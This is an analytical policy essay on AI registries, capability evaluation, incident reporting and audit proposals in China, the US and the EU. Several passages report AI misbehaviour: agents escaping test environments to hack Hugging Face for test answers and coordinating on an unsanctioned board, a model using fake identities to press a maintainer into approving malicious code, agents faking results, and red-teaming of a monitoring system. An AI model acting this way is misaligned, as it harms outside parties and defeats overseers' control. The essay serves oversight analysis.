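Later rules support this in one respect, because having a working registry clearly made it easier to impose new requirements. China reused the filing duty for synthetic media and then for chatbots, and in 2025 it built the labelling of AI-generated content into the existing registration procedures, according to Pi and colleagues, who likewise call the system "regulatory scaffolding".

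It is less clear that officials learned from the filings themselves what to ask. The large additions to the required documents followed new products, above all chatbots, whose risks to censorship were obvious without a registry. The most informative addition was the test account. Officials may have asked for it because the written filings had proved inadequate, which would support Sheehan and Du's view, but there is no public explanation of the decision.

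A registry also needs officials who can use it. McKernon and colleagues would keep a Western registry inside government, with little outsourcing, partly so that its staff gain technical expertise and can share it with the people who write AI policy. They warn against relying on the industry's own expertise, citing the US Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft.

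Officials also expand a registry towards the risks they already care about. China's registry came to require much more detail on training data, blocked words and harmful outputs, but the documents that Pi and colleagues list still include no figure for training compute. A Western registry that began with names and addresses could also grow for years without covering dangerous capabilities, unless its officials had both the authority and a reason to ask about them.

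## Why dangerous capabilities can stay out of view

An official with the authority to ask about dangerous capabilities may still get no useful answer, because the developer may not know what its own model can do. A model develops its abilities during training, without engineers programming each one, and some of them surprise the people who trained it. To learn whether a model can break into a computer network, someone has to test it on one.

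### Why a description is not enough

A model's size, training data and architecture predict its abilities only loosely. A developer can use scaling laws to forecast that its next model will be better overall, but not whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack. Training data is a slightly better guide for specialised models, such as those trained on biological sequences, but general models mostly learn from a large share of the public internet, so descriptions of their data look much alike.

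DeepSeek made R1, released in January 2025, by further training the base model behind V3. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but R1 was much better at mathematics. A filing that listed size, architecture and main training data would have looked nearly the same for both.

Capability evaluators start with a task that would matter if a model could do it, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program. They give the model the tools and time a determined user would have, perhaps a programming environment and several days. They may also train it to stop refusing, since someone who stole the model could do the same. Their results depend heavily on this work, which they call elicitation.

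Suppose a model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts to break into a certain kind of system. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once has a 98 percent chance of seeing it fail. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87 percent. A test with one attempt would therefore badly understate the danger from a hacker who can easily retry.

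An evaluation sets a minimum on what a model can do. Success at a task proves that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failure proves much less, because a better tool or a different prompt might have changed the result. If a developer files a statement that it found no dangerous capability, officials need to know how hard it tried to find one.

Evaluators have no settled standard for elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities. In September 2024 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, urged the US AI Safety Institute to expand its draft guidance on elicitation. The problem may be getting worse. In November 2026 METR's researchers concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly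 and becoming harder to measure. Some tests are now so easy that several models solve nearly every task, so the scores no longer show which model is stronger.

### What China's large-model tests measure

Chinese officials question a chatbot before launch, so the large-model filing could in principle reveal its capabilities. Pi and colleagues describe this filing as focused on models' "latent technical capability and structural risk". The CAC does not publish what it tests, as Bit Wise notes. The best public evidence is the national standard that companies use to prepare, and it suggests a different focus.

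The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Its introduction names filing, testing and evaluation among its uses, and regulators and outside testers may also refer to it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the English translation is titled, lists 31 types of risk in five groups. For each type, a company should have a minimum number of test questions and, in the first two groups, of blocked keywords:

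| Group | Types | Examples | Questions per type | Keywords per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 | None set |
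| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 | None set |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for instance in medicine | 20 | None set |

The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the company must update it monthly. The minimums for the individual types add up to only 1,130 (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the company can choose the topics of the other 870. The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it weekly.

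A model passes if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. The standard sets this rate for all the risks together. If a bank had 2,000 questions, 20 of them about one risk, a model could fail all 20 and still score 99 percent. That may be tolerable for defamation, where each bad answer does limited harm, but it would be a poor rule for weapons, where one correct answer to the wrong person could matter more than thousands of harmless ones.

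Two smaller question banks test when the model refuses. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the first two groups of risks. The other has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The second bank stops companies from passing the test by making their chatbots refuse anything sensitive.

The standard bars any training data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Assessors verify this by sampling at least 10 percent of the company's own records of its data checks.

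None of the 31 types names weapons knowledge, cyberattack or loss of control, though a careful company might put a question about explosives under the promotion of terrorism, harm to health or the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. The test would still measure what the model writes, and a refusal counts as a good answer. A model that knows a great deal about explosives but refuses to discuss them would get the same score as one that knows nothing about them.

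A capability evaluation is meant to distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous capability from one that has it but refuses to use it. The test accounts that Chinese companies provide without a moderation layer remove only the filter around the model, so the model still refuses as it was trained to. Officials who wanted to know what it could do would need a version without those trained refusals, or the time and skill to get around them.

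The standard also has many security requirements, mostly concerning attacks on the model. Companies must audit their code, look for hidden backdoors and monitor what users type for malicious input. These requirements don't make companies check whether the model could attack other systems, or whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, would stay within its instructions.

It is also unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies, according to the standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

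Chinese officials know about the risks that the filing process doesn't cover. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses misuse of weapons knowledge, cyberattack and loss of human control. But the framework is guidance, and it does not require companies to pass tests for these risks to get a filing number. China's 2026 rules on AI companions don't require such tests either.

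The CAC could fairly easily add a thirty-second type of risk to the list, and its past practice suggests it might start asking about that risk before anyone amended the standard. But a bank of questions would test some dangerous capabilities better than others. Officials could learn something about a model's knowledge of weapons by asking it questions, provided it answered. To test hacking, they would need to build computer systems for the model to attack and watch it for hours or days, rather than just read its answers.

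### What DeepSeek's first filing could have told a reader

DeepSeek is the obvious test case for the registry because it had an entry in June 2024, well before the rest of the world noticed it. A careful reader of the few published fields could have concluded that the company had an AI product for the Chinese market and had started to deal with the regulator. Officials had the fuller file, including the data sources and the model's architecture, and might have recognised an unusual design if someone with the right expertise had read it.

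No one could have found V3 or R1 in the June filing, because DeepSeek released V3 six months later and R1 a month after that. A filing describes a product at one moment, and a company's most important model may come later. Providers must report changes to their filed information, but a much stronger model can run under the same product name, purpose and category.

A registry field for training compute would not have helped much, since even DeepSeek's V3 fell below the Western thresholds. V3 attracted attention partly because DeepSeek had achieved so much with so little compute, and an official who ranked entries by training compute would have placed it too low.

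Outsiders discovered how strong DeepSeek's models were by using them. The company had published V3's weights and a technical report, so researchers could run their own tests on the model and compare it with American ones. If DeepSeek had kept its models for internal use, its June 2024 registry entry would have looked the same, and outsiders might have learned of the models' abilities much later.

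The registry was still of some use in DeepSeek's case. When the company became important, the CAC already had the name of a person responsible for its algorithm. The CAC may also have known the company well through channels that leave no public trace. But the published record supports only the claim that the registry identified DeepSeek early, not that anyone could have used it to predict the company's rise.

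### Anthropic's August report and METR's assessment

American companies publish much more about their models than the CAC's registry does, yet a similar gap appeared in 2026 for one capability, speeding up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help build the next ones, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than regulators expect.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

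Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was arguably accurate, but it understated the acceleration because readers could not tell whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, or that the company thought it might be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

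METR then made its own estimate, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held around fifteen interviews. The team saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try the models itself. Most members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

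Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment very uncertain.

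Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that its progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone. Even well-informed outsiders had underestimated the speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected it to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A registry that added models at release would have led its readers to underestimate it too.

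Readers of METR's assessment can't check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

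Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing the evidence could make the problem worse if it explains how to do AI research faster. But the public has to trust METR, and METR has to stay on good terms with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

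In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the evidence was uncertain and close to the threshold, Anthropic may not have hidden a settled fact, but its public report stated only which side the models were on.

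Testing can change what readers may reasonably believe about a model's risks, as it did with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

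### Models that entered other companies' systems

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's most advanced models got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. They were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking, according to Fortune (2026), and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it on July 21.

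The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, records that Anthropic's agents also hacked outside companies during security tests. In another case, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute has found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three of the summer's incidents Level 2 on its loss-of-control risk scale and asks whether the leading laboratories have crossed a shared capability threshold.

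A dangerous capability became visible when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may well have known from its own evaluations that the models were skilled hackers, but it evidently did not foresee that they would use the skill on a real company during a test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers push it, and they may reveal little about what it tends to do when left alone.

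Neither China's registry nor the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues would have called for listing these models before a public launch. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk. The summer's incidents are strong evidence for that view.

Outside experts examined the attack on Hugging Face, but within narrow limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They looked mainly at the period from July 7 to July 13, when the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure,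 how OpenAI had investigated the attack, or what OpenAI planned to change.

OpenAI redacted little that mattered to the conclusions, so the main limit was scope. Finding out whether the attack was an isolated case requires looking at what happened before and after it. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They add that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it.

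*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's own internal report as evidence, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Even so, people who see only a company's report can check its reasoning but can't verify the facts it relies on.

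METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

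Some misbehaviour may have gone unnoticed. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected working systems. But a developer can report only the misbehaviour it detects, so gaps in its monitoring can leave some misbehaviour unreported.

### A duty to report dangerous capabilities

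Lawmakers could respond to these gaps by requiring developers to tell the government what they find. On June 25, 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act to do this. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), frontier developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would pass the most serious incidents on to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

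Such a duty would add a great deal to a registry of names and addresses. It would apply to findings made between scheduled filings, when the registry might otherwise receive nothing new. It would also cover capabilities, not only incidents, so a developer would not have to wait until its model had harmed someone to report a danger.

Anthropic would also have much less reason to redact METR's evidence in a confidential report to the government, since Commerce does not build competing models. Officials could have read the private version of the August report, including the estimate just below two and the warning that the true figure might be higher. At present Congress would probably have to demand such material, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

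The bill's main weakness is the word "discovering". A developer can report only what it has looked for and found. The chance that a dangerous capability reaches the government is roughly

chance that the developer tests for it × chance that the test draws it out × chance that staff recognise it as reportable × chance that they report it.

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 90, 50, 80 and 90 percent. The government would then learn of about 32 percent of dangerous capabilities. If heavy penalties made every company report everything it recognised, the share would rise only to 36 percent. Better elicitation that raised the second figure from 50 to 80 percent would bring the share to about 52 percent without any change in reporting. A penalty for silence mainly affects the last step, and in this example most of the capabilities that go unreported are missed before then.

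A reporting duty could even make dangerous capabilities less likely to be found early. Like a filing that counts bad results against developers, it gives them a reason to test less. Some developers would still test because they want to know whether their models are safe to run. The pressure to test less would be strongest on a company that was short of money and close to a launch.

It can also be hard to say when a company has discovered something. The acceleration of research at Anthropic is harder to date than the discovery of a hacked server. If the reporting threshold were a factor of two, the seven days might have started when the company's central estimate came out just below two, when its staff wrote that the factor might be higher, or when METR calculated 1.97. They might not have started at all, since some reasonable analyses gave figures as low as 1.1. A company could also delay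 reporting by continuing to refine its estimate.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would choose which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. Developers know most about what their models can do and how to measure it, so their help is hard to avoid, but they also have an interest in high thresholds. Outsiders could check the thresholds only if the department published them. AI Safety Newsletter reports that the White House is not releasing its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities. If Commerce also kept its thresholds secret, outsiders could not tell whether a developer that reported nothing had found nothing or had found a capability just below the threshold.

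More specific questions, like those the Commerce Department planned for its quarterly reports in 2024, would help. If the form also required developers to answer "not tested" for any capability they had not tested, officials could see those gaps. An answer of "tested, nothing found" would still depend on how hard the developer had tried to find the capability. A developer that gave its model one attempt at each task could truthfully give that answer even if the model succeeds once in fifty attempts.

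## Audits and government testing as checks on a filing

If a developer reports that it tested a model and found no problems, officials can't tell how good the tests were unless someone outside the company examines them. American lawmakers have proposed that private auditors, government testers or both do this. European Union officials can already demand access to a model.

### Private auditors

The most detailed American plan for auditors is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The duties grow with the size of the company:

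| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports on new models; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

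According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the top tier contains roughly five companies.

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. A company could pass by following a weak framework, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for what a framework must address.

The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would have the harder job of judging whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months, simultaneously to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier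 would have to report this within seven days.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary, not the verifier, could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that refused to let the verifier in would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

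If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, Commerce would have until August 28 to write the rules for verifiers. Even if it licensed the first verifier that day, the largest developers would not need to hire one until August 2028, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since July 23, when the House referred it to two committees. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The July bill would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that this Congress does not pass before the next one convenes in January 2027.

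Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement in SB 315, one of the state laws the July bill was meant to displace. The American Enterprise Institute groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731) at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a plan for "frontier examiners", state-licensed independent experts who would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The plan would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models. This threshold is meant to include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. Such companies could fall outside both New York's present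 register and the FRONTIER Act's, because each also requires a minimum revenue.

These developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. They would also report any significant increase in a model's risks or its ability to automate research within 72 hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has suggested similar federal disclosures (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). An examiner could compare a company's quarterly figure with its internal records. METR did something similar at Anthropic this autumn, but only because the company allowed it.

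The bill would also let DIGIT, the New York office that runs the register, limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. DIGIT would need to know how much computing power a developer had, but the disclosure statement does not require that information. Much of the hardware may be in other states, so courts would probably have to decide how far New York's authority extends. The legislature's two-year term ends in December, so the sponsors will presumably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

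### Who pays, and what the auditor may see

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its auditor and pay it. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee for the yearly audit could not depend on the result. But a developer that disliked a report could hire a different auditor next time. With about five companies in the top tier, an auditor would depend heavily on each client. To keep one, it might give a questionable safeguard the benefit of the doubt, which would not require lying.

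The main protection against this is the licence. Commerce would have to revoke it if a model that the verifier had passed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier that cared only about money would overlook a weakness whenever

q × V < f,

where q is the chance of losing the licence over it, V is what the licence is worth, and f is the income from keeping the client happy. If the licence is worth $100 million and the client $20 million, overlooking the weakness pays as long as q is below 20 percent. Most weaknesses never lead to a disaster, so q could easily be lower than that. The bill would raise it by letting officials order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings.

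The same rule might make verifiers too cautious. Since a written warning protects a verifier's licence, the verifier has a reason to list every weakness it can think of, and officials could then miss the one that matters. Lawsuits would do little to make verifiers more or less cautious, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

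A regulator could avoid much of this problem by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from developers itself. The FRONTIER Act already requires developers to pay fees to cover the cost of the register, so the department would have a way to collect the money. Auditors would still not be fully independent of the industry, since they might hope to work for it later. A separate bill published by the New York State Senate would let the state bar verifiers' employees from taking jobs with frontier developers for some time after they leave. That would reduce the temptation but make it harder to recruit people whom AI companies want to hire.

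The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and verifiers fairly generous access. They could see the unredacted records and systems they reasonably needed, and speak to staff. In the yearly audit, the developer could make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The developer's restrictions on a licensed verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it had seen.

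The FRONTIER Act would have changed the position of the outsiders who looked into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, complained to StateScoop that the outsiders had only limited information and a few days. Under the act, the audited company could still redact the public version of a verifier's report, but the Under Secretary would have the full text and could review whether a redaction was too broad.

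The bill does not expressly give verifiers a version of the model without its trained refusals, or enough computing power to test it for several days. Its reference to "systems" may cover both, but a developer could dispute this. Without them, a verifier could thoroughly check the developer's account of its tests and still learn little about what the model can do.

### Testing by the government

Government testers do not depend on developers for business, and some have access to classified knowledge about weapons that a private auditor would lack. Congress has not given them the right to examine models. One Senate bill would have provided 45 days' access to a model before its release, but senators blocked it on September 30, 2026.

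A day earlier, President Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The accord at first had no dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed deadlines with the companies for four of the accord's central goals.

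The accord gives each company until December 31 to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, Stan reports. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, though the accord may still have some effect because six competitors have promised the same thing by the same day and a company that fails will stand out. But each company will hire its own auditor, without the licensing rules that the FRONTIER Act would impose.

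The federal government also has a voluntary scheme for examining models before release, which Trump ordered in June. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned in July whether it was truly voluntary. Hashim and colleagues go further, writing that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, American officials already have some of the informal power over releases that Chinese officials gained through the large-model filing, and companies have no statute setting out grounds for refusal or a right of appeal.

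Three senators have discussed a more formal power that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The draft was not among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in early December.

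Of those three, the SAFE AI Act gives government testers the largest role. They would work inside AI companies and apply government standards before a model's release and before its internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, though it has a Republican sponsor as well as Democratic ones.

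Testing a model before internal use would reveal its capabilities before the company starts to rely on it, which no register does. But developers often use unfinished versions of a model. A law would have to specify which version must be tested, or the testers might arrive after engineers had used the model for weeks.

New York is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Shanklin (2026) writes in *New York will independently test AI models* that the centre will check companies' work rather than rely on their claims. What it can find will depend on its access. If it can test only the versions customers get, it will see models only after release and with their refusals intact.

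### Inspection in the European Union

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It usually starts by asking a provider for documents. If these do not show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

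The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access, up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Unlike with a yearly audit, the Commission can choose when to inspect and what to examine, which makes it harder for a company to prepare a good impression. But officials need some reason to inspect, and they may get one only after something has gone wrong.

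The first major case may begin soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month, because both had disclosed that their AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such testing, according to The Next Web. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. By their argument, the Commission has no authority over what happened if the escaped models were unreleased and the company was testing them.

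The same article withdraws the exemption for "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That definition does not cover agents that got out by accident, even though they hacked real companies. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would mean very little there if everything before release were exempt.

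The exemption still has a purpose, and a court might read Article 55 as applying only once a model is on the market. In that case the Commission could examine the companies' released models, and perhaps the safety procedures behind them, but not the tests in which the agents escaped. Internal use would then be nearly as hard for regulators to see in Europe as in China.

The main checks compare as follows:

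| Check | Who looks | At what | When | If the company refuses | Level of visibility added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Auditor hired by the developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Once a year | Up to $1 million a day | A check on the description |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Licensed private verifier | Whether safeguards are adequate, including for internal use | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Up to $1 million a day | Description; capability if the verifier tests the model |
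| RAISE Act 2.0 | Examiner with a state licence | Safety practices and risk assessments | Alongside the company's quarterly reports | State can seek court orders against dangerous activities | Description, including automated research |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | Safety of its models | After December 31, 2026 | No penalty | Depends on what the auditor may test |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The model | Before internal use or release | Commerce can block the model | Capability |
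| EU AI Act | Commission or its experts | Documents, the model and its source code | When the Commission has a reason; disputed before release | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover | Description and capability |

Only the accord and the EU's act are in operation.

### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other institutions, makes the main argument for combining company filings with outside checks. It starts from the premise that AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait.

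The report proposes collecting evidence first. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves the precautions to them for now. Legislators then write better rules using what the companies disclose and what officials find when they check those disclosures. The American Enterprise Institute likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

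The argument for disclosure depends on verification, because without it legislators learn what companies want them to know, and later rules may be worse as a result. California's SB 53, the law that the report is about, requires no independent audit, so for now it relies much more on trust than on verification. The report acknowledges that the law is only a first step and says California must strengthen its means of evaluating models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

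The cost of an audit, the first objection critics of mandatory checks could raise, is small for the companies concerned. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Suppose a full audit required far more and cost $10 million a year. The smallest "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would add 3 percent to that spending. For the smallest company in the top tier, it would add 0.3 percent. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, defended it on similar grounds, saying that it covered only a "handful of companies" and spared start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

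Qualified staff are harder to find than funding. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes, in a single line of its definitions, the federal office that would write the rules and license the verifiers. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that oversees SB 53. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but auditors, regulators and developers evidently recruit from the same small group.

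Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets or that hackers will steal them from the auditors. To address this, the FRONTIER Act sets confidentiality rules, provides for work on the developer's premises, and exempts verifiers' reports from public-records requests. For state regulators, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

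These protections have drawbacks, because an auditor who cannot copy anything will find it hard to prove a disputed finding later, and each additional state that receives a report is another place from which it could leak. However, much of what a regulator needs is less sensitive than companies fear. For example, officials can learn that a model can plan a cyberattack without learning how the company trained it.

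The third objection, that the tests are not good enough, is harder to answer. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods rather than fix one in law, and revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. The newsletter Policy Gradients makes a related case for using the industry's specialists, with Commerce setting the licensing criteria and stepping in only when a risk is imminent.

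This works well for failures that happen often and do limited damage, because officials can see which verifiers miss them. It works less well for catastrophes, where the first evidence of a bad method might be the catastrophe itself. Competition could also favour lenient verifiers as long as developers choose who verifies them.

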